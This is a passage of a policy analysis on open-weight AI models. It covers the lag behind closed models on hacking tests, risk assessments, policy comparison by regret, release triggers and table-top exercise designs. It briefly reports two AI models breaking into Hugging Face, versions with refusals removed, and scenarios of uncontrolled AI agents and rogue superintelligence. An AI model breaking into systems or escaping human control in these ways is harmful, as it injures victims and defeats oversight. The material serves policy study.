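The estimate is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the software maker finds every flaw an attacker would, which is unlikely. It also assumes that attackers have to wait for an open model as good as the closed one. The Firefox experiment suggests that they may not, because a weaker model can use a published fix to find the flaw. When a maker publishes a fix before users get it, the danger starts at publication. For the hospital in the table, that means 120 days of exposure on average, and 210 if it has just missed an update, however long the lag is.

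The estimate also applies only where a fix exists. The equivalent steps against a new virus are developing, approving and producing a vaccine, and a difference between 4 and 7 months would matter much less there.

### Whether leading developers keep publishing weights

At the end of 2026, the leading open developers still publish their models' weights soon after announcing them. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights three weeks after announcing the model. Moonshot AI planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, and in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* it promised K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days.

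Past behaviour is a weak guide here because so few companies are involved. Moonshot and Z.ai made the open models that did best in the British and American tests. Both answer to the same government, whose draft export controls would give it a say over future releases. The US government is also pressing Moonshot, and has accused it of using banned chips. A company can also stop releasing open models at any time for commercial reasons.

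If one of these companies stopped, the lag would hardly change, because its rivals are close behind. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If all the Chinese developers stopped, the lag would depend on American and European developers, which trail them on general capability. Nobody has published a good estimate of that lag, so at least one scenario needs to assume a much longer lag, even though every recent measurement points to a short one.

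Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Moonshot withheld the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners and offered a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. A team that tracks only whether weights are released would miss these choices, so it should also record how long the developer waited and what it withheld.

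### A marginal-risk assessment: Inkling

Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small show how a marginal-risk assessment works. The lab's reasoning comes down to four questions.

**Do the models do anything dangerous that existing open models can't?** In the lab's own tests, both models scored similarly to other open models. The four outside testers (FAR.AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and Apollo Research) found nothing in Inkling that would meaningfully increase the danger.

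**Do open-weight models make an existing danger easier to reach?** A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it is easier to use or adapt. The lab considered this risk because Inkling handles images and sound and is easy to customise. It concluded that Inkling would not widen access to dangerous capabilities much, since people can already download models that are as strong or stronger in those areas.

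**What happens without the refusals?** Versions trained to comply with harmful requests did no better on weapons and hacking than existing open models.

**Are defenders already facing this level of threat?** The lab judged that they were.

OpenAI had earlier used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss and compared it with rival models without it. This weakness in the comparison strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training, and gpt-oss would then have added even less.

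Both companies compared their models with the open models available at the time, and that baseline keeps changing. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that it would not push the limits of freely available models. Its 81% on the exploit test adds nothing to the 85.7% that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored, but it is almost 48 points above the score of Kimi K3, the best open model that AISI and CAISI had tested in July. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one with Kimi K3 shows how much the danger grew in three months.

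### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model on a hacking test. The best open model scores 24%, as GLM-5.2 did on ExploitBench, and the best closed ones score 76%. After 18 releases, each 3 points better than the last, the open models have caught up, and every release has met the regulator's limit. If nine developers each publish a model every three months, this takes half a year.

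The regulator might not notice the individual steps. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on some of their tests, so a 3-point gain can look like no gain. A developer could truthfully report 18 times in a row that its model was not significantly more dangerous than what was already available.

Small gains can also have large effects when an attack has many steps. If an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and a model has the same chance of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole attack is the single-step chance raised to the 32nd power.

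| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
| --- | --- |
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

If three releases each raise the model's success rate on each step by 2 percentage points, its chance of completing the whole task rises from one in ten to nearly three in four. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not equally hard, but small gains per step have the same large effect in any long chain where one mistake ends the attempt.

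Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A regulator could compare each new model with the open models of a fixed date, say January 2026, so that the baseline doesn't move as models improve, and set a ceiling that no open model may cross without a full review. The difficulty is fairness, because the developer of the eighteenth model would have to stop for a total that 17 others had contributed to, and would point out that stopping removes only the last 3 points. The regulator would have a stronger case if it had announced the ceiling before the first release.

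## Comparing four policies across four scenarios

A ministry with a set of scenarios and some measurements still has to choose a policy. Because nobody agrees on a single path for AI up to 2030, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for rules that work on several. A simple way to look for such rules is to score each policy in each scenario and see which one never does badly. The scores below are invented. A real ministry would use its own, and would learn most from seeing which changes to the scores change which policy does best.

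### Four scenarios for 2027 to 2030

As in the UK government's set, no scenario includes action by the government that is making the decision.

**A. The lag holds and defences keep pace.** Open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, the lag AISI measured in 2026. Software makers get early access to each new closed model and use it to fix flaws, and hospitals pay technicians to install the fixes within weeks. Criminals use open models too, but mostly against already patched systems. Clinics, schools and small countries build what they like on published weights. The European scenario set left out this kind of future.

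**B. The lag shrinks and defences fall behind.** By 2028 open models match closed ones within a month. An ordinary company that needs 150 days to get and install fixes is exposed for four months after each advance, and a hospital that needs 210 days is exposed for six. Attackers remove the models' refusals the day the weights come out. Ransomware gangs that used to need skilled hackers now need only money for computing power.

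**C. Leading developers stop publishing weights.** Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek offer their best models only through paid services, because Beijing refuses them licences or because they want the revenue. Existing weights stay in circulation but fall further behind each year. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Countries that build national models on Chinese weights would need another base. Mistral is the obvious candidate, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects that already use its models, including in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

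**D. One bloc restricts release while another continues.** The United States and its allies might forbid publishing models above a capability threshold while Chinese developers keep publishing them, or the reverse. Attackers everywhere then download the models of the bloc that still publishes. The two blocs stop warning each other about new capabilities, so defenders hear of them late. There was a hint of this in June 2026. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observes that Moonshot and Z.ai released new open models within days of the US order that took Anthropic's two models offline. Transformer calls the Chinese models comparable to the American ones, although AISI's tests in July found GLM-5.2 level with closed models several months older.

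### Four policies and their losses

The government in this example runs a mid-sized country that has a few open-weight developers of its own. It is considering four policies:

- **Free release.** Developers may publish any weights.
- **Domestic ban.** Developers in the country may not publish a model above a capability threshold.
- **Staged release with platform duties.** Developers above the threshold must widen access in steps. Hosting platforms must check who rents the most capable models and take down variants built for crime.
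- **Free release plus defence.** Developers may publish any weights, and the government spends heavily on monitoring, on fixing flaws and on technicians to install the fixes.

Each loss is the sum of the harm from misuse, the benefits people miss and the cost of the policy itself, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 100.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free release | 5 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
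| Domestic ban | 50 | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Staged release with platform duties | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Free release plus defence | 15 | 55 | 15 | 40 |

The ban loses 50 in scenario A because it takes away useful models and prevents almost no harm. Businesses would put the loss high. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, who speaks for nearly 200 technology companies, calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models. A ministry could defend a lower number, because Godfrey's members have an obvious interest in opposing a ban, and a ban above a high threshold would not affect most of the models they use.

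In scenario B, the ban still loses 60 because foreign developers keep publishing models. In scenario D, the ban does slightly worse than free release because attackers have the foreign models either way, while local defenders lose the domestic ones. Staged release does better in D because duties on platforms also cover foreign models that local companies host.

In scenario A, free release plus defence loses 10 more than free release alone because it includes a defence programme that turns out to be unnecessary.

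### Regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, take the measure from the statistician L. J. Savage. They picture people in the future comparing what their predecessors chose with what those predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight. With losses, the formula is

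regret = the policy's loss in a scenario − the smallest loss any policy has in that scenario.

In scenario B, staged release has the smallest loss, at 50. Free release has a loss of 90, so its regret is 90 − 50 = 40. The same subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest loss in the scenario | 5 | 50 | 15 | 40 | |
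| Free release | 0 | 40 | 5 | 30 | **40** |
| Domestic ban | 45 | 10 | 15 | 35 | **45** |
| Staged release with platform duties | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 | **15** |
| Free release plus defence | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **10** |

Savage's rule is to pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is free release plus defence. It is not the best policy in A or B, but it scores within 10 points of the best policy in all four scenarios.

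Staged release has a lower loss than the ban in all four scenarios, which is a more basic problem for the ban than its figure of 45. No view about which scenario is likely can make the ban the right choice, so someone who favours it would have to argue that the loss figures are wrong.

Other rules can give other winners.

| Rule | Free | Ban | Staged | Free plus defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
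| Smallest average loss, if all four scenarios are equally likely | 46 | 54 | 35 | **31** |
| Smallest worst loss | 90 | 75 | **50** | 55 |
| Smallest largest regret | 40 | 45 | 15 | **10** |

A government that cares only about the worst case should choose staged release, though the margin is narrow. Someone who trusts forecasts would weight the scenarios by probability, and Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Free release beats free release plus defence only in scenario A, by 10 points, and does worse by 35, 5 and 30 points in B, C and D. If B, C and D are equally likely, free release has the lower expected loss only when the chance of A is above 70%. An optimist who puts A at 60% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% should both prefer free release plus defence to free release, so they don't need to agree on the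 forecast to choose between the two.

### How assumptions decide the winner

Three changes to the losses each produce a different winner. The table gives the largest regret of each policy.

| Assumption | Free | Ban | Staged | Free plus defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original losses | 40 | 45 | 15 | **10** |
| The ban binds all suppliers, so it loses only 10 in B | 80 | 45 | **40** | 45 |
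| The ban binds all suppliers and also loses only 25 in A | 80 | **35** | 40 | 45 |
| Original losses, except that open models help defenders, so free release loses only 50 in B and 40 in D | **5** | 45 | 15 | 10 |

A ban that stops every developer in the world from publishing dangerous models nearly solves the problem in B. Its loss in D stays at 75, because D by definition has one bloc that refuses to join. Its regret in A is still 45, so it does not win unless its loss there also falls, for instance because the threshold is set so high that it affects few useful models. A supporter of a ban therefore has to show that other countries will join and that the ban can be narrow. The first depends on treaties, so a single government cannot assume it.

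The second row also shows that the rule can reverse the ranking of two policies whose losses have not changed. A better ban makes both free release plus defence and staged release look worse in B, but it raises the first from 10 to 45 and the second only from 15 to 40, so staged release moves ahead. Because a policy that nobody can carry out can affect the choice between feasible ones, the table should include only policies that the government has the power to adopt.

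Lempert and colleagues list further faults in Savage's rule. It can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. When a group uses it, the rule counts a view equally however few people hold it, and participants can steer the result by lying about how seriously they take each future. Officials who use regret should also show the average. In the third row, the ban has the lowest regret, at 35, but its average loss is 35, compared with 31 for free release plus defence.

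**Open models that help defenders.** The last row is the scenario that supporters of free release describe. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an intruder is evidence for it. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the newsletter writer thezvi replies that an open model can at most make attackers and defenders equal, which is still bad because attackers do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Attackers also used to be short of talent, since most skilled people do not want to be criminals, but a capable model lets attackers replace talent with money. The reply is convincing for software that people patch slowly, but less so for a company like Hugging Face, which needed help at once and could not get it from closed models.

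If open models help defenders that much, they would presumably also help under free release plus defence. Suppose they cut that policy's losses to 45 in B and 35 in D. Free release still wins, with a largest regret of 5 against 10, because the defence programme now adds 10 points of loss in A and removes only 5 in each of the other scenarios. The choice between these two policies depends on whether the defence spending reduces losses in the bad scenarios by more than it adds in the good one, which is the kind of question finance ministries are used to debating.

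### Robust decision making

This comparison, with four scenarios and sixteen invented numbers, is a simplified version of robust decision making, a method that normally runs on a computer. Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed it for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the results. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and then finding the best policy for it, as they would in ordinary analysis.

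The analysts sort what they know under four letters. For open-weight models they might write:

- **X, uncertainties outside the government's control:** the lag, the speed at which users install fixes, and whether foreign developers keep publishing.
- **L, policy levers:** the four policies, and mixtures of them.
- **R, relationships:** how access to a model and unpatched software combine to produce victims.
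- **M, measures of success:** the number of victims, the value of the models people use, and the cost to the budget.

A program then combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one policy with one possible state of the world. People look at maps of the results and suggest a policy that seems to do reasonably well in nearly all of them. The computer searches for cases where that policy fails. People repair it or propose another, and the search starts again. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* adds a step in which analysts identify clusters of futures where the policy fails and weigh the downsides of hedging against each cluster.

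Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust, and they ended up with a strategy that changes as evidence comes in.

The search for breaking cases also works on the small table. Free release plus defence looks safe because the table assumes that the spending produces protection. If the government paid for excellent fixes but hospitals did not install them, the policy's loss in B would be 100 (90 from free release plus 10 for the programme), and its regret would rise from 5 to 50. Staged release would then be the better choice.

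If the spending achieves everything planned, it cuts the loss in B from 100 to 55. The policy keeps its lead over staged release as long as that loss stays below 65, so the programme has to deliver more than 35 of the planned 45 points, or about 78%. Public technology programmes often fall short by more than the 22% this allows. A ministry that prefers this policy should worry less about the lag than about whether hospitals get the update at all.

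Lempert and colleagues warn that leaving out a future that turns out to matter does more damage than including an impossible one, because analysts can always remove the impossible one later. A team that deletes awkward combinations at the start risks the more damaging mistake.

The method is weaker when applied to AI, because nobody has a tested model of how a higher score on a hacking benchmark affects the number of victims. RAND's analysts could draw on economic data and known physical limits. Running more simulations doesn't correct a bad assumption. The method still handles this uncertainty better than forecasting does, since it needs only a range of plausible relationships. But the range has to be wide, and there may be no policy that does well across all of it. Officials would then still have to decide which failures they can accept.

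Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nevertheless recommends the approach for frontier AI. People who cannot agree on how likely a disaster is can still agree on what each of them would do if certain things happened.

### Adaptive pathways

A policy does not have to last until 2030. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a sequence of policies, with agreed points for changing from one to the next. Haasnoot and colleagues developed the method for Dutch water management, where the sea may rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100.

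The analysts first define success, for example as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. They then work out each possible action's **tipping point**, the conditions under which it no longer meets that definition. The action's **sell-by date** is when those conditions arrive, which is earlier in some scenarios than in others. This date only needs to be roughly right. The analysts draw the actions as lines on something like a metro map, with a terminus at each tipping point and stations where the government can change lines. In their Dutch example, the existing water system would be adequate for about 30 more years, and improvements would add about ten.

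The map also shows which choices rule out others. The Dutch could protect the land around a large lake by letting its level rise with the sea or by building huge pumps. A higher lake would also store water for droughts. If the government builds the pumps and holds the level down, it gives up the extra storage.

For open-weight models, a ministry might define success as an ordinary company being able to install fixes before an open model with the same hacking skills appears. If installing fixes takes 150 days, free release reaches its tipping point when the lag falls to 150 days. AISI's range for the lag, four to seven months, includes 150 days, so free release may already have passed that point.

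Free release plus defence lasts longer. If the programme cuts the 150 days to 90 and the lag shrinks by 30 days a year, the policy works for four years from a starting lag of 210 days, or for one year from a starting lag of 120 days. The ministry should therefore adopt it now and start preparing the policy that will replace it, which on the original losses would be staged release.

If the government needs a year to pass the rules, hire testers and vet the defenders who will get early access, it has to begin when the lag is still 90 + 30 = 120 days. If it waits until the tipping point, it will spend the following year with a policy that no longer works.

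Some of the policy changes on this map cannot be fully reversed. A country can switch from staged release to free release in an afternoon by publishing the models, but switching back affects only future models. Haasnoot and colleagues cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that people who cannot foresee a technology's side effects should prefer decisions they can correct. His argument favours staged release over free release whenever the two score about the same. It also favours defence spending, which a government can cut the following year.

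### Three triggers

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish a signpost, the information a government tracks, from a trigger, the value at which it acts. The three triggers below are for a government that starts with free release plus defence, and their thresholds are examples.

| | Tighten early | Respond to harm | Loosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Measure** | The lag on the national AI institute's hacking tests, every quarter | Attacks in which investigators confirm that an open model did work the attackers could not have done themselves | The share of sampled hospitals and utilities that install a critical fix within 30 days |
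| **Threshold** | 120 days or less, twice in a row | One attack that closes an emergency department, or cuts off power or water, for over 24 hours | Above 90% for two quarters in a row |
| **Owner** | Director of the AI institute | Head of the national cybersecurity agency | National audit office |
| **Action** | Start preparing staged release. Once it is in force, vetted defenders get 90 days with any model that beats all open ones, before publication | Within 72 hours, ask hosts to suspend the model and its known variants, and send crews to patch similar sites. Pause publication of stronger models for 60 days | Cut the 90 days of early access to 30 |

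The table has to name the test used to measure the lag. The lag is already 93 days on the general index that Raschka uses, so a trigger that didn't specify a test could have been met before it was adopted. On AISI's hacking tests, the trigger would be close to being met. The third trigger counts installed fixes because a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety.

**Threshold.** Mengesha warns that false alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Suppose a quarterly test wrongly shows a short lag one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a trigger that needs one bad result has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm over the 16 quarters from 2027 to 2030, while a trigger that needs two in a row has about a 13% chance. But waiting for the second test delays a genuine alarm by three months, which is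 most of the lag the trigger is supposed to protect.

A vague threshold is worse than a slightly wrong one. Mengesha cites experiments in which players share the cost of preventing a climate disaster. When players don't know where the threshold for disaster is, they stop contributing, even though they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. Officials find it hard to agree on what counts as a crisis even in exercises.

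**Owner.** One named official has to decide whether a trigger has been met. The audit office owns the third trigger because the agency that runs the patching programme would otherwise be judging its own work. Indicators also need annual funding. Without it, according to Mengesha, they become occasional check-ins that give no warning.

Each action needs legal authority beforehand. The 90-day period and the pause bind only domestic developers, so for a foreign model the government can only ask platforms to delay hosting it and start patching sooner. A 60-day pause also punishes developers who had nothing to do with the attack, so it should end automatically unless the government can show a court or parliament why it should continue.

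Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written down capability levels at which they must add safeguards, but Mengesha finds that each company's rules cover only its own actions, and that no company knows what the others, or the government, would do in the same situation. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, utilities and agencies file in advance what would make them act, what they would do, and what they have set aside to do it. Companies might post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. Developers can promise very little once they have published a model's weights, so for open models the most valuable entries would come from hosting platforms, which can promise to take down a named model within a set number of hours.

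Loosening deserves the same care as tightening, because developers have little reason to accept a scheme that only ever gets stricter. Lempert and colleagues note that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice until somebody else has to make it. A government that sets a trigger with no date for its first test, or no budget for the action it requires, is probably doing this.

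### Waiting for a first serious incident

The second trigger comes close to what Scott Alexander expects governments to do without any plan. Alexander writes a blog that many people worried about AI read, and is neutral on open weights. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* advised those readers not to campaign against open models until something goes wrong. The argument has four premises:

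1. Closed models stay about six months ahead. If they are safe, their users have six months to prepare for what open models will be able to do.
2. People resent even small costs of preparing for a threat and then overreact once it arrives, as they did with 9/11 and COVID.
3. The first harm will be survivable. Criminals will do some billions of dollars of damage, and governments will then panic and ban open weights, long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorists are mostly incompetent. The median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.
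4. Supporters of open weights are too strong to defeat in advance. Fighting them would use up influence that safety campaigners need for dangers that give no warning, above all a takeover by superintelligent AI.

Alexander adds that open weights could keep ordinary people from depending on a few companies. He says supporters deserve a chance to prove the pessimists wrong, although it would "shock" him if they did.

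This is sensible advice for campaigners with limited influence. For a government, which has a different job, the third premise is the one that matters. It is true only if a useful warning comes early enough for the government to act before the serious harm.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that a warning may never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in danger. As a rough calculation, if attempts happen at random, *r* times a year on average, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With one attempt a year and six months between the two levels of danger, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With three a year, the chance falls to 22%. But an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators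 discover that AI helped. If they discover it only half the time, the chance of no warning rises to 47%.

Alexander's second reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. It probably will, since attacks are common, but investigators would still have to show, without a developer's logs, that an open model was responsible.

**Whether governments then act on open models.** A small test came in the summer of 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress responded with an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill in effect exempts open-weight models, because it covers only hosted models and nobody can switch off a downloaded one. When a reporter asked whether the break-in had come up during the OpenAI chief executive's tour of Congress,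 the answer was "not really". Politicians did react, as Alexander's second premise predicts, but they showed little curiosity about the break-in, and their bill dealt with the kind of model that had caused it. An attack with an open model might well lead to a bill about open models. In the United States it would also lead to a lawsuit over whether weights are speech.

A ban passed after the first incident can prevent the next, more dangerous release, but it can't recall the model that caused the incident or any other published model. Criminals keep those models permanently and may get more out of them as the software for running them improves. To prevent the next release, the ban must take effect before it happens. Moonshot's last big improvement in exploit writing took only three months. If a government needs nine months to trace an attack, pass a law and enforce it, developers moving at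 that pace could release three more such improvements first, and none could be recalled. Foreign developers can keep releasing models even after the ban takes effect.

Alexander's forecast can be added to the loss table as a fifth policy. Suppose the government allows free release, then imposes a domestic ban after an incident halfway through the period in B and in D. The loss is the average of the losses under free release and the ban, which is 75 in B and 72.5 in D. The largest regret is 32.5, in D, where the panicked ban makes things slightly worse. This is lower than for free release (40) or an immediate ban (45), so Alexander is right that waiting can be better than banning early. But it is much higher than for staged release (15) or free release plus defence (10). If the government responds to the incident with staged release instead of a ban, the largest regret of waiting falls to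 20. These figures make waiting look better than it is, because they assume that a late policy works as well as an early one from the day it starts.

Much of the harm from waiting therefore comes from choosing the wrong policy in a hurry, which a government can avoid by agreeing on its response beforehand. It can also spend on defence before anything happens without the fight that Alexander wants to avoid. The companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance are already asking governments to invest in defensive tools.

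## Testing plans in table-top exercises

A table-top exercise is a structured discussion in which people handle an invented crisis without touching any real system. A facilitator tells them what has happened, they decide what to do, and then the situation changes. The EU held its first such exercise on cyber defence at ministerial level in September 2017, according to *An insight into crisis scenarios, simulations and exercises*, by the EU's security research institute.

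Comparing policies in a table of losses assumes that a government can carry out the one it chooses, and an exercise tests whether it can. For example, under one trigger in the previous section, an official asks hosting platforms to suspend a model within 72 hours. In an exercise, the official has to say which law allows the request, who knows whom to call at a foreign platform, and how anyone found out which model the attackers used. Missing authority, missing information and slow coordination are easy to overlook until someone has to answer such questions.

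### The "Day After" method

RAND developed the best-known table-top exercise format to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from government, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations. In each scenario someone had used nuclear weapons, and the teams had to draft options for an imaginary president. The purpose was to find out which issues and options would come up.

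In 1995 RAND used the method for cyberattacks, with a scenario about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic Information Warfare* that they ran it six times in five months and revised it as they went. The participants' first recommendation was to put someone in the president's office in charge, and they also wanted an immediate assessment of how vulnerable the country was. They never agreed on how serious the threat was, although they almost always became more worried during the exercise.

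*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-top exercise whose current version takes two hours and needs no preparation by the players. Between 10 and 16 people play the president's senior security advisers. An expert briefs them, and they discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they needed.

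In a scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it until the second turn, when investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. The players wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. After an attack with an open-weight model, officials could remain unsure who was responsible for longer, because they would not have a developer's logs.

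The format also works for other dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used it for a scenario about AI and biology. The capabilities identified included monitoring the spread of dangerous AI and better early warning of outbreaks.

### The RAND Europe exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 1 July 2026) presents findings from the exercises most relevant to open-weight policy, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members.

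In turn one, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. This support gives the government leverage over the company, but also a reason not to use that leverage, because acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. In turn two, a competitor's open-weight model with equal capabilities and few safeguards appears, and the government loses its leverage.

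Officials had no agreed threshold for what counted as a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one when they should have been responding. They had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. In 1995, American participants had asked for much the same assessment of their own country.

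Coordination with other countries was too slow for the crisis. Officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks with only a few trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. They discussed using the crisis to win money and political support for lasting improvements, which is easier during an emergency than before one.

The table lists the six priorities participants identified. The other two columns show how much each priority would help in either turn, as inferred from the scenario.

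| Priority | Turn one: FlowGPT | Turn two: open-weight competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | Officials can start responding sooner | The same, but no developer can report how widely criminals use the model |
| Systematic reviews of cyberdefences | Officials know what to protect first | The same, and more important because they can't restrict the model |
| Independent experts to evaluate models | Government relies less on the developer's account | Experts can download the model and test it without permission |
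| Specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations | Useful | Useful |
| International arrangements that can start quickly | Help with attackers and victims abroad | Also needed to reach hosting platforms abroad |
| Regular information from developers | Public funding and contracts give the government leverage | Of little use, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies |

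Five of the six priorities keep most of their value in turn two. The proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Of those two, only the simulated attacks would still help then.

The same issues dominated in all three countries, partly because the exercises shared a scenario. It included a national champion and an open-weight model, so officials were bound to discuss both. The lack of a threshold and of a baseline review is better evidence of a common problem, since those gaps probably exist in the officials' real jobs too.

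### The Ottawa workshop

Canada tried a broader and slower format. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants read a background paper beforehand and discussed the scenarios in small groups. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports what participants said without naming them.

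The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures. They chose five, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments neglected extreme futures.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but in use everywhere | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, and perhaps one breakthrough from matching them at everything | Instability, and too much reliance on AI |
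| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligent systems under human control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligent system under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction |

Open models come up only in passing. The background material lists publishing weights as one of the factors that increase the number of frontier developers. In AI Stall, competition between open and closed models makes AI cheap for everyone, and criminals do serious damage because defenders are slow to adopt it. In Precarious Precipice, most countries and even large companies have their own advanced models.

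The conclusions give reasons both for and against open release. The recommendations include limiting the spread of AI systems that could help attackers cause catastrophic harm. But one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands", which is an argument for wide access. The participants could leave this tension unresolved because no scenario required them to decide whether a developer may publish a model.

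Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the proposed responses into "no regrets" actions that would help in most scenarios, such as protecting digital systems from cyberattack, and "necessary bets" that would matter mainly in one. They want governments to start on both, because there may be no time to prepare a bet once it is needed. This is reasonable for an emergency plan that takes little effort to write, but less convincing for a burdensome measure such as a ban on publishing weights, which governments would greatly regret if its scenario never arrived.

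A workshop like this helps officials consider futures they would otherwise ignore, but it doesn't show whether they could act in any of them. Some games do both. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players steer AI development through possible futures. They report recurring patterns, including AI races that made the world less stable and conflicts between companies' interests and those of their countries.

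### A half-day exercise on an open-weight release

In the RAND Europe scenario, officials face the open-weight model only after it has appeared. An exercise about a release should start while somebody can still stop the release. The design below takes four hours and tests the policy of free release plus defence, including its triggers. All names, numbers and events are invented, and organisers should adapt them to their country.

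**Roles.** Eight players sit in the main room as the ministers for the interior, health, justice, finance, digital affairs and foreign affairs, the head of the cybersecurity agency and the director of the national AI institute. The facilitator plays the prime minister's chief adviser. Four more players sit in a second room as the developer, a hosting platform, a software maker and a hospital's IT manager. They answer questions in writing but volunteer nothing, and each answer takes ten minutes. This shows the ministers how little they know unless they ask. Where possible, people should play jobs they know.

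**Briefing (20 minutes).** The facilitator explains the rules and hands out a page of assumptions about what the model can do and how quickly criminals adopt new tools.

**Turn one (70 minutes).** A domestic developer will publish its new model's weights in 11 days.

| Minute | Information | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The AI institute has finished half its tests. The model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Is this enough evidence to act on? |
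| 20 | The software maker needs 60 days to fix the flaws the model found, and hospitals need another 90 to install the fixes | Who pays for faster installation, and from which budget? |
| 40 | The developer says a foreign rival will publish an equal model within a month, and that clinics are waiting for this one | Allow the release, ask for a delay or order one? Under which law? |

**Break (15 minutes).** The organisers adapt turn two so that the domestic model is in circulation if the players allowed the release, or the foreign model if they delayed it.

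**Turn two (70 minutes).** Thirty days have passed, and a copy without refusals is on several platforms.

| Minute | Information | Decision |
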